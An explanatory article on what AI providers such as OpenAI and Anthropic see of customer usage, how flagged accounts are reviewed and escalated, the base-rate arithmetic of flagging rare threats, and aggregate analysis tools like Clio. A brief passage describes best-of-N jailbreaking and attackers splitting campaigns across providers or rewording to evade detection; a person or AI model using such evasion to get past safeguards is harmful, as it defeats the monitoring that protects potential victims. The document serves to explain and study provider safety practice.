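# What AI providers learn from customer usage, and what they owe when it alarms them

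## What a provider can and cannot see of its customers' use

An AI provider is a company that runs an AI model and gives other people access to it. Members of the public can type questions into the provider's own app, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Businesses can connect their software to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another, and many build products this way for their own users. In both cases, the text normally goes to the provider's computers, which send back an answer, so the provider can keep a copy of each. Usage data consists of these copies and records of the account, payment, time, location and volume.

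Providers need this data to bill customers, repair faults and stop abuse. Sometimes they also find something alarming in it, such as a user describing a plan to hurt someone, a cluster of accounts belonging to a fraud ring, or thousands of unrelated conversations drifting in a worrying direction. People disagree about what a provider should do with such knowledge. The answer depends on how much the provider can see, which varies a good deal with how the customer reaches the model.

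### One request, from keyboard to model and back

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the data the company collects from ChatGPT users. Account data includes the user's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. When the user sends a prompt, OpenAI receives the prompt and any attached files, images or audio, along with the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the date and time, and details of the device. OpenAI works out the user's general area from the IP address, and receives a precise location only if the user chooses to share it. It also records which features the person uses and receives information from outside security and safety partners.

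Programs called classifiers automatically sort traffic by type and risk as it passes through. For API traffic, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs", which may contain the prompt, the response and the classifiers' output.

How long all this lasts depends on the product. OpenAI gives its periods for the app in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and for the API in its developer documentation. Anthropic's periods appear in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, for consumers, and in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, for businesses. As of late 2026 the defaults were these:

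| Content | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Saved chat in the consumer app | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| Request through the API | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Content linked to a rule violation | Longer, where safety, security or law requires it | Up to 2 years for the text, up to 7 years for the classifier scores |

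OpenAI may keep a "temporary" chat, which never appears in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Anthropic may keep the chats of consumers who allow training on their data for up to five years in de-identified form. Anthropic's two descriptions of its API default do not quite match. The company promises on its privacy pages to delete data within 30 days, while *API and data retention*, written for developers, states that the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. Both statements can hold if Anthropic deletes most requests well before the thirtieth day, but the difference would matter to an investigator who wants last week's traffic.

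Under a 30-day limit, a provider normally deletes the text of an API conversation after 30 days unless a classifier flagged it when it took place. If the police ask about an unflagged conversation after two months, the provider may have only account and billing records.

### Zero data retention

Some business customers, including hospitals, banks and law firms, do not want a provider to keep their text for even a month. Providers offer these customers zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and responses after returning the answer. OpenAI requires prior approval for this, and Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation.

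Under zero data retention, customers' text still passes through the provider's computers, where real-time classifiers examine it. The provider also keeps account details, billing records and usage statistics. The arrangement does not cover features that need storage, such as file uploads and batch jobs. Both companies also make exceptions for dangerous content. OpenAI keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them, and Anthropic may keep any flagged exchange for up to two years. A provider can therefore still notice a bad request, but it usually has no record of earlier requests to compare it with.

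By 2026 both companies had concluded that this loss was becoming serious. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will get past the model's safeguards. Each variation may look harmless alone. Anthropic argues that state espionage and data extortion also become visible only across many requests. Since June 9, 2026, it has therefore required 30 days of data retention for its strongest models on every platform that offers them. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six such models and a temporary exemption that lets eligible customers keep zero data retention for their own internal applications. The exemption is meant to last until those customers can move to a new scheme that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

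OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system called Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across a customer's related requests while the text stays in storage that the customer controls, or under encryption keys that only the customer holds. When the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert, but its staff do not get the text, even of a flagged exchange, unless the customer shares it. This is enough information for OpenAI to cut off an abusive account, but it gives the company little basis for judging whether a particular person is about to be attacked.

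### Five routes to a model

**The provider's own app** gives the fullest view of customers' use. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a McGill University safety test of four chatbots, describes the consumer app as the model plus the vendor's full set of runtime checks, tied to a logged-in account. The provider can see the conversation, the account's history and at least a claimed identity. If the account belongs to an employer's subscription, the employer's administrators may be able to read the conversations too.

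**Direct API access** gives the provider much less of this information. Steel and colleagues call the API the vendor's thinnest deployment. The provider knows which organisation or developer pays, how many requests arrive and when, and by default it keeps the text for a limited time. But a script may be sending the requests, and a single request may contain only part of a task whose purpose doesn't appear in the text.

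**An app built by a business customer** puts another company between the provider and the person typing. The provider receives the person's words, but the business customer holds their name and email address and often manages the rest of the relationship. OpenAI offers a partial remedy called a safety identifier, a stable code that the business attaches to each end user's requests. OpenAI recommends identifiers but doesn't require them, and it asks businesses to hash the username or email address first, which means scrambling it so that the code doesn't reveal who the user is. The provider can then tell that the same unknown person sent forty requests, and can act on that person alone. OpenAI's guidance on safety checks describes blocking a single identifier after a high-confidence violation. Without identifiers, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the entire organisation may temporarily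 lose access because of one user's suspicious hacking activity.

The identifiers do not carry over automatically between OpenAI's APIs, and a blocked user can return under a new account unless the business prevents it. Anthropic is testing a comparable feature that lets a business register an end user, or a company to which it resells access, so that Anthropic can attribute requests to that entity. Under either scheme, the provider must ask the business customer who the person is.

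**When a model is hosted on another company's cloud**, its developer may not see any of the text customers send or receive. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. Under its *Data retention* terms, AWS keeps and reviews whatever a given model requires, and does not share the content with the developer. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS stores all traffic for 30 days and may conduct human review of the flagged part, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For most OpenAI models, AWS stores only flagged traffic. Microsoft similarly gives OpenAI no access to prompts or answers from the OpenAI models in its Foundry service, and authorised Microsoft employees examine suspected abuse.

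Which company can see a customer's use of Claude depends on the product, not just the cloud it runs on. Anthropic handles the data for Claude in Microsoft Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS, while Amazon handles it for Claude on Bedrock. An attacker who divides a campaign between Bedrock and Anthropic's own API therefore leaves part of the evidence with each company. Anthropic argues for retaining data because some attacks can be detected only by examining many requests together, but neither company can examine all the requests in a campaign divided this way.

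**Downloaded weights** leave the developer unable to see how the model is used. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and some developers publish theirs. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately, and no request, log or payment reaches the developer. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security specialist Schneier (2025) predicted that within a year malicious actors would run their models locally "and we won’t have this kind of visibility". OpenAI was still finding and publishing cases on its own service in June 2026, so it had not lost that visibility entirely by then. A provider cannot count how much activity had already moved to privately run models.

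### An early view, with large gaps

An AI provider may see a crime at an earlier stage than most institutions that watch for it. A social network sees the finished post and a bank sees the payment, but an AI provider may see the draft and sometimes the instructions behind it. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users involved in an influence operation who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins across several social media platforms. The same users had it polish their internal work reports, which revealed how they tried to keep the operation secure. An outside investigator looking at the resulting posts would have had to guess at most of that.

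A provider also has a wide view of its customers' use. Someone who receives a fraudulent message usually knows only about that message, while the provider may hold the template the sender used to make hundreds. The provider can also see activity across borders, which a police force often cannot. The OpenAI report that prompted Schneier's comment covered ten cases, four of them probably Chinese in origin and others with apparent links to Cambodia, the Philippines, Russia and Iran.

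The provider often does not know who is typing. Anthropic describes its identity verification as a measure for "a few use cases", so for many accounts the name is whatever the user entered. An IP address identifies a connection, which several people may share and a user can disguise. The provider also cannot see what happens after the user closes the window. A stalker, a novelist and a teacher preparing a lesson may all send the same request for a threatening letter. OpenAI notes that malicious users can also disguise a threat as routine research.

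Organised groups also spread their work across providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use in another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published that February, reports that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that some actors use different models at different stages. Each provider in such a case sees only part of the operation. That part may be the most revealing, but the provider cannot tell this from its own records.

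### Three kinds of alarm

Usage data can raise three quite different alarms, and much of the disagreement about what providers owe comes from treating them as one.

One kind of alarm is about a person who may hurt themselves or someone else. The evidence may be a single conversation, the danger may be hours away, and a useful response usually requires a name and a place. The provider is most likely to have these when the person uses its own app.

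Another case involves an organised actor misusing the model, such as a scam network, a hacking group or a propaganda office. The evidence is in connections between accounts and requests over weeks, so it matters a great deal how long the provider keeps records. The provider usually has more time to respond and can ban the accounts itself, though the actor may move to a rival provider.

The last is about a pattern across many users. For example, questions about one dangerous drug combination might triple in a month without any user breaking a rule. Naming individuals would be pointless. The useful information is the number of questions, which a provider can in principle share without identifying anyone.

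The people who might usefully be told differ accordingly:

| Who might be told | A person who may hurt someone | An organised actor | A pattern with no culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Yes, with a crisis line or a warning | A ban notice; more detail could help the actor adapt | All users, through a notice in the product |
| The business customer | Yes, if it alone knows who the user is | Yes, if the actor works through its app | Yes, if the pattern appears in its product |
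| The victim | The person under threat, if identifiable | The people or firms under attack | Nobody in particular |
| Police | Yes, if the danger looks serious and near | Yes, where there is evidence of a crime | No suspect to report |
| A regulator | Where a law requires a report | Where a law requires a report, or where a security agency can warn others | Yes, especially a health or safety body |
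| Rival providers | Possibly, at a high cost to privacy | Yes, since they may host the same actor | Yes, to check whether they see it too |
| The public | Rarely, because it exposes an individual | Yes, through a published threat report | Yes, through published statistics |

OpenAI's privacy policy allows most of these choices. The company may share personal data with government authorities, industry peers or other third parties for several reasons, including public safety, and it can alert a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's if it detects a serious safety concern. But the policy does not apply to content that OpenAI processes for API customers. The customer's contract and privacy law govern that content, so what OpenAI is allowed to do with an alarming message may depend on the app in which someone typed it.

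## How an account is flagged and reviewed

A provider with hundreds of millions of users cannot have its staff read every conversation, so it runs automatic checks, and staff look at the small part that the checks pick out. A flag is an automatic signal that a conversation or account may break the rules or show danger. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026), the main example here, describes what happens to a user whose conversations suggest violence, from the first flag to a possible call to the police.

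### How a flag arises

OpenAI says it uses classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching, blocklists and "other monitoring systems" to examine what users write and how they behave.

A classifier learns from labelled examples to score new text for a category, such as violence or fraud. The provider chooses a cut-off and flags any text that scores above it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are versions of Claude, each set up to detect one kind of violation. Anthropic can run several at once during a conversation. Together they must process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so each check has to use little compute.

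A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. It can compare a long passage with a written policy and may detect, for instance, that the intended victim is a character in a story. It takes more computing than a simple classifier, so a provider might use it only on text that a classifier has already flagged. OpenAI does not say what order its tools run in.

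In hash matching, software computes a short code, called a hash, from an uploaded image and compares it with the hashes of known illegal images. Anthropic uses this method on its own products to find child sexual abuse material. It reliably identifies images already in the database but can't detect new ones. Blocklists have a similar weakness because they contain fixed entries, such as phrases or web addresses, and a user can get round them by rewording. When someone describes a planned attack in their own words, the provider has to rely on classifiers and reasoning models.

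People raise alarms too. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company also acts on reports from users and outsiders.

Some automatic responses take effect before any employee looks at the case. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes software that blocks a response if a classifier finds that it goes against the model's safety training. Anthropic can insert extra instructions during a conversation to steer Claude's answer and, in a narrow set of cases, can stop Claude from answering. In late October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon be able to end a chat when the user seems fixated on violence. OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Mistakes at this stage do fairly little harm, since an innocent user loses a conversation or, at worst, temporary access to an account.

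### What the reviewers decide

At OpenAI, trained staff with limited access to user information assess each flagged conversation or account inside secure systems. Software can detect a worrying phrase but miss what the user meant, so staff read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. The previous twenty messages will often show whether "He'll be sorry on Friday" is a line from a screenplay or a real threat.

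The reviewer has to judge whether the user broke OpenAI's rules and, separately, whether the user may carry out an act of violence. Asking for help wording a threatening letter breaks the rules even if the user would never act on the threat, and a user who does intend violence may write nothing that breaks a rule.

If the case looks harmless or low-risk, the reviewer can dismiss it or move it down the queue. If the user has committed a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately, and it may ban the same person's other accounts. It also has milder measures, such as warnings and limits on access, and considers past violations when choosing among them. If a user appeals successfully, OpenAI reverses the action.

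A case that shows signs of serious real-world harm is escalated to people in the company with more authority or expertise. OpenAI escalates only a limited subset of cases. Its investigators assess the overall level of risk using what the company calls "structured criteria", and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

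In a structured assessment, staff ask the same questions about every case instead of relying on a general impression. This makes two investigators more likely to reach the same result and lets a manager check how they reached it. OpenAI does not list its questions in this description, but it does say that a case can qualify even if the user has not mentioned the target, means and timing of an attack. Requiring all three would miss anyone who kept one of them private, but a looser test also flags more people who were never going to attack anyone.

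### How other providers' reviews differ

Anthropic uses a similar mix of software and staff. Its older statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes counting each user's violations and setting thresholds that trigger an automatic action or a review. Staff audit the classifiers and decide borderline cases. *Building safeguards for Claude* describes warnings and, at most, account termination. It does not describe a separate assessment of whether a user will commit violence, though Anthropic may carry one out. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) covers a Florida arrest report in which a Claude flag led to human review and then to the police, but Anthropic had not confirmed the case.

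Google and Microsoft describe their procedures mainly for business customers. Microsoft first classifies text by type and severity of harm, then measures how often and how severely a customer's traffic breaks its rules. Authorised employees confirm or correct the flag. As of July 2025, Microsoft required these employees to get a team manager's approval for each request to access the text and to use specially secured workstations. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers its Gemini API, limits manual review to projects that are consistently suspicious, a standard that would be better suited to catching a spam operation than a single frightening conversation.

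For most of its own models, Google logs a customer's prompts for abuse monitoring only after a classifier detects something suspicious. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* allows Google to store those prompts for up to 90 days. Staff may read them and ask the customer for an explanation, and a customer that does not fix the problem may lose access. This is a sensible way to deal with a company whose app is generating spam, but it is slow if one of the app's users is about to attack someone.

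Some business customers are exempt from human review. Google by default exempts those with a Google Cloud Master Agreement when they use its own models, and Microsoft exempts those it has approved for "modified abuse monitoring". If a user of an exempt customer's service describes a planned attack, nobody at the provider will normally read the message through this process, however accurate the classifier is.

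### Signals spread over time or across accounts

Some dangers don't show up in any single message. Suppose a user asks when an office building closes. The question is ordinary unless the same user spent an hour last week describing a grudge against someone who works there. A classifier that checks one conversation at a time will probably flag neither conversation.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy called safety summaries. A specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier exchanges that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests of cases involving harm to others, ChatGPT's safe-response performance improved by 52% when the warning signs were in separate conversations.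 The company's updates improved that performance by 16% within one long conversation.

Those tests used conversations designed to be difficult, and they measured how well ChatGPT answered, not how often a flag is right. OpenAI also scored the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistake in a note could make a later, innocent question look sinister.

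Anthropic uses a related technique, hierarchical summarisation, to find harmful hacking and misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. Software summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together for account-level signs of misuse, such as an automated propaganda operation. Anthropic also compares an account's activity with typical usage to spot sudden spikes, and checks its findings against outside reports and hacker forums.

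Organised groups usually work through several accounts. In an October 2025 report quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, OpenAI said it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a cluster of accounts promoting a supposed research institute in Israel. The institute's website carried copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia.

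An investigator can follow a group like that from one account to the next because its members share a purpose, a website and working habits. A lone person planning an attack offers fewer such leads, and the most useful one may be a link to that person's own earlier account.

### Why banned users come back

Because providers rarely check identities, a banned person can usually open another account with a new email address. People can also use ChatGPT without logging in, although OpenAI applies stronger protections to logged-out use. The perpetrator of the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in British Columbia, had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first.

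The new account also starts with a clean record, so any system that counts violations or looks for patterns over time has to begin again unless the provider can connect the two accounts. OpenAI takes steps to detect and stop new accounts by people it has banned, but doesn't say publicly how. Its advice to other developers gives an idea of the usual methods. *Build with child safety in mind* suggests using usernames, email addresses and device IDs to ban offenders, and watching for people who try to get round a ban.

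A determined user can change each of these. The provider can accept weaker evidence of a link, such as a shared internet connection, but then it may ban a housemate or everyone in a library. Criminal groups have more reason than most to keep trying. When OpenAI acted against a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, it banned the existing accounts and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

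A ban can also make a dangerous person harder to watch. If they move to another provider or run a model privately, the first provider can no longer follow the conversation that alarmed it, and anyone who sees their later conversations will not know about the earlier one.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Very few users are planning an attack, which makes accurate flagging difficult. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to medical testing. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

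Three numbers determine how many flags are right. Let *p* be the share of users who are planning an attack, *r* the share of those planners whom the detector catches (its recall), and *f* the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags. Then:

share of flags that are right = (*p* × *r*) ÷ (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct. In an invented example, a provider has one billion users, and 1,000 of them (one in a million) are planning an attack. The detector catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It produces 900 true flags and about one million false ones, so its precision is about 0.09%, or roughly one correct flag in 1,100.

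If human reviewers then keep 80% of the true cases and only 1% of the false ones, 720 true cases and about 10,000 false ones remain. The share of flags that are correct rises to 6.7%. But the detector has missed 100 of the 1,000 planners and reviewers have dismissed another 180, so 280 go unidentified.

The table changes one of these invented numbers at a time.

| Change | True and false flags | True and false cases after review | Share right after review |
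|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 and 1,000,000 | 720 and 10,000 | 6.7% |
| Half a billion users | 450 and 500,000 | 360 and 5,000 | 6.7% |
| One user in 100,000 is planning an attack | 9,000 and 1,000,000 | 7,200 and 10,000 | 42% |
| One user in 10 million is planning an attack | 90 and 1,000,000 | 72 and 10,000 | 0.7% |
| Detector catches 99% | 990 and 1,000,000 | 792 and 10,000 | 7.3% |
| Detector catches 50% | 500 and 1,000,000 | 400 and 10,000 | 3.8% |
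| Detector wrongly flags 0.01% | 900 and 100,000 | 720 and 1,000 | 42% |
| Detector wrongly flags 1% | 900 and 10,000,000 | 720 and 100,000 | 0.7% |
| Reviewers keep 95% of true cases | 900 and 1,000,000 | 855 and 10,000 | 7.9% |
| Reviewers keep 0.1% of false cases | 900 and 1,000,000 | 720 and 1,000 | 42% |
| Reviewers keep 5% of false cases | 900 and 1,000,000 | 720 and 50,000 | 1.4% |

Flagging fewer innocent people greatly increases the share of flags that are correct, while catching more real planners barely changes it because there are so few of them. The number of users doesn't affect this share, but it does determine how many innocent people are flagged.

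In practice, a provider that lowers the classifier's cut-off to catch more planners will also flag more innocent people. Suppose a lower cut-off raises the share of planners flagged from 90% to 99%, and the share of innocent people flagged from 0.1% to 1%. After review, the provider would have 72 more true cases and about 90,000 more false ones, or about 1,250 extra false cases for each extra planner found.

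Before any flag, the odds that a given user is planning an attack are one to a million. The detector flags 90% of planners and 0.1% of other users, so a flag multiplies the odds by 900. The reviewers multiply them by another 80 (80% against 1%). Together, the two stages multiply the odds by 72,000, which brings them to only about one to 14.

OpenAI's escalation stage could in principle remove most of the remaining false cases. If investigators kept 80% of the true cases and 5% of the false ones (these figures are also invented), 576 true cases and about 500 false ones would remain, so slightly more than half of the flags would be correct. But the process would by then have missed 424 of the original 1,000 planners. Each stage also needs new information. The false cases that reach an investigator, such as a novelist's convincing first-person murder plot, have already got past a classifier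 and a reviewer, so a third reading of the same text may not help much, though account history or an earlier ban might.

The calculation also depends on what a provider counts as a correct flag. All the "false" cases above are people who are not planning an attack, but some of them will have made threats or asked for help with something forbidden, and banning them may be justified. A flag can therefore be correct as a finding that someone broke the rules but wrong as a prediction of violence, and a provider that reports a single accuracy figure needs to specify which it means.

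Flags for more common problems are much more likely to be correct. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. With the hypothetical detector's error rates, about 57% of flags for such conversations would be correct, compared with 0.09% of flags for planned attacks. This assumes that the detector works equally well for both. A flag counts as correct here if the indicators are present, even though most people who express suicidal thoughts do not act on them.

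### What providers have published about accuracy

OpenAI's April 2026 description omits the real numbers needed for this calculation, including error rates for the classifiers and reviewers and counts of flags, dismissals and bans. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* and Google Cloud's description of its abuse monitoring give no error rates either. Anthropic has published some classifier tests, including attempts by testers to get past the classifiers, in a May 2025 report on the safeguards for its ASL-3 standard, a set of stricter protections for more capable models. A classifier can do well on such tests and still be bad at predicting which angry users will hurt someone.

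OpenAI's April description also doesn't show how often the experts who help with difficult cases are right. OpenAI's October 2025 study offers some indirect evidence. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses in serious mental health situations, and they agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. That is above the 50% expected from coin tosses on a yes-or-no question, but far from complete agreement, and experts can agree and still be wrong. They were also judging a chatbot's answer that they could read in full. Predicting what a stranger will do from one side of their life is probably harder.

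Providers would have trouble measuring some of these errors even if they wanted to publish them. They can have a second reviewer check a sample of flags to see whether the users broke the rules, and successful appeals reveal some mistakes. Missed attackers are much harder to count. In the invented example, the detector misses 100 planners among nearly a billion unflagged users, so a random check of one million of them would most likely find none. The provider may learn of a miss only when an attack reaches the news. False predictions are also hard to count, because if a banned user never attacks anyone, the reviewer may have been wrong or the user may have changed their mind.

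OpenAI has begun to publish a little about the last stage of the process, referral to law enforcement. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 and says they are helping to disrupt violent plots. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not say how many users or conversations were involved, or how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027 with data on how well its safeguards worked in the second half of 2026, but it has not committed to specific metrics. If it published the number of flags, the share that passed each stage of review and the known outcomes of referrals, outsiders could replace at least some of the invented numbers with real ones.

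## How providers summarise millions of conversations without reading them

Aggregate analysis looks for patterns across many conversations without singling out the people in them. It can show a provider what its users commonly do. A classifier picks out conversations that match a danger the provider already has in mind, but aggregate analysis sometimes finds a problem nobody has built a classifier for.

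The best-documented tool for this kind of summary is Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues built at Anthropic (*Clio*, 2024). The company renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), but most research still uses the old name.

### One conversation through Clio

Dana, an invented user, is a 34-year-old nurse at a small village clinic. After a run of night shifts, she tells Claude that the antihistamine she took hasn't helped her sleep and asks whether she can add one of her prescribed sleeping pills. She also names the clinic and complains about its manager. Clio starts from a random sample of conversations, which includes hers.

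Clio first extracts "facets", which are attributes of a conversation. Ordinary software can work out some of them, such as the number of messages, and a language model supplies others, such as the language or the user's request. For Dana, the model might write, "The user asks whether it is safe to combine an antihistamine with a prescription sleeping pill." Anthropic instructs the model to leave out private information, so this summary should omit the clinic and the manager. Anthropic used a small, cheap model for this step because it has to run once for every conversation.

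Another model then turns that sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so a question about "hay fever tablets and sleeping tablets" ends up near Dana's although the two share few words. Clio groups the embeddings with a standard method called k-means. The analyst chooses a number of groups, *k*, and the software places *k* centre points among the embeddings. It assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its conversations, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. Dana's conversation is now in a cluster with, say, 340 others.

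A larger model receives a sample of the cluster's one-sentence summaries, along with some from neighbouring clusters for contrast, and writes a title and short description, again with instructions to omit anything private. Dana's cluster might be titled "Advise on combining sleep medicines".

Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. It counts accounts as well as conversations because one person could have had all the conversations in a cluster. If only a dozen people had asked about sleep medicines, Clio would discard the topic at this point. Another model, the privacy auditor, scores the remaining clusters from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes descriptions that contain private information, such as the name of Dana's clinic.

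A large run can produce thousands of clusters, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. "Advise on combining sleep medicines" might sit under "Answer questions about medicines", which sits under "Provide health information". An analyst can browse the clusters as a map or a tree and see how a cluster has grown over time or which languages its users write in. In an ordinary research run, the analyst can't open Dana's conversation.

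All this is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

### How accurate the summaries are

Nobody knows the true mix of topics in real traffic, so to test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy stayed above 92% in every language. On a second artificial set, about subjects such as drug manufacture and extremism, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attributed part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which affected both the analysis and the quality of the test conversations.

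Reviewers also checked Clio's real output by hand, reading 200 conversations and judging 96% of the summaries accurate. The inaccurate summaries usually left out some of the topics covered in a long conversation. In a separate check of 183 clusters, about 3% of the conversations didn't clearly belong in the cluster where Clio had put them.

These results show that the tool is good at identifying what a conversation is about, but Anthropic found that it did less well on harder questions when outsiders used it. *Enabling independent research* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. The Oxford group studied how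 people felt while using Claude, and METR studied how much time coding agents save.

The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and their sizes. A badly worded question could therefore produce misleading categories that nobody could check against the text. The partners first tested questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but people use Claude for more serious work than the WildChat users did, and some questions that worked well on WildChat failed on the real data. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected a wording problem.

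Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns about a bias that matters for safety work. When asked to name a problem in each conversation, Claude will name one even when there is none. The instructions for naming clusters also favour clear descriptions of harm, so a cluster of ordinary legal guidance may be named "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. Each conversation can go into only one cluster, though about 10% cover several topics. The published accuracy figures do not cover judgments about Claude's behaviour or a user's emotions.

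Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended clusters to learn what those categories contain. A cluster with an alarming title is a reason to investigate further, but its size is a poor estimate of how many users are doing what the title describes.

### Finding misuse and correcting the classifiers

Anthropic also runs a version of Clio for safety work, which it discloses to users in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*. This version omits the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy auditor. A small number of authorised staff can trace a result to individual accounts and read flagged conversations, so the claim that nobody reads the conversations applies only to the research version.

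Tamkin and colleagues describe a case in which Clio grouped many accounts that were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke a rule, so a classifier that examined them one at a time had nothing to flag. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and removed them. Another cluster exposed a network that used one elaborate prompt structure for sexual role-play across many accounts, and in a third investigation, staff found people reselling access to Claude. Some of these groups varied their wording enough to get past software that searches for matching text, but because the meaning stayed similar, so did their embeddings.

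Anthropic does not ban anyone based on a cluster alone. A cluster about search-engine keywords could easily include a shopkeeper who wants more visitors.

Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its safety classifiers. Claude gave each of 500,000 sampled conversations a concern score from 1 to 5, and the team compared the average score in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they disagreed helped the team find the classifiers' mistakes.

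Where the classifiers flagged many conversations that Claude rated as low concern, the flags were probably wrong. The classifiers flagged requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs are full of personal details. They also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and programming questions that touched on security. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

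This comparison uses Claude's scores as the ground truth. They matched human ratings well in a check of 200 conversations (a rank correlation of 0.84), but the comparison would not reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers both make. Still, it is an easy way to find whole categories of innocent people whom a classifier keeps flagging.

### Sorting messages into fixed categories

OpenAI took a simpler approach in its main study of ChatGPT. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) chose the categories first, then had language models sort messages into them. The study drew on 1.5 million conversations from consumer plans, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Chatterji and colleagues found that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025 and that use was growing faster in lower-income countries.

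*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) summarises how the system protects privacy. Software called Privacy Filter removes personal details, five classifiers label what is left, and OpenAI publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users. One classifier sorts conversations into 24 topics, and another decides whether the user is asking for information, giving the model a task, or expressing themselves. The classifiers would label Dana's question as "asking", unrelated to work and related to health.

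*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) includes a prompt of this kind, used to classify whether the last message is likely to be part of someone's work. "Rewrite this HR complaint" counts as work and "does ice reduce pimples?" does not. The model can answer only 1 or 0, so its output can't include details from the message, such as the name of a clinic.

Fixed categories also allow comparisons between months, or between one company's users and another group. Another paper titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), about India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, applied OpenAI's published topics to user-donated conversations to show where the company's overall picture is incomplete. OpenAI now publishes regular figures by region, age group and task through a programme called Signals.

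A fixed list of topics can't reveal a category that nobody thought to include. If thousands of people began asking about mixing the same two medicines, Clio could group those conversations into their own cluster, while a fixed list of 24 topics would show at most a small rise in health questions.

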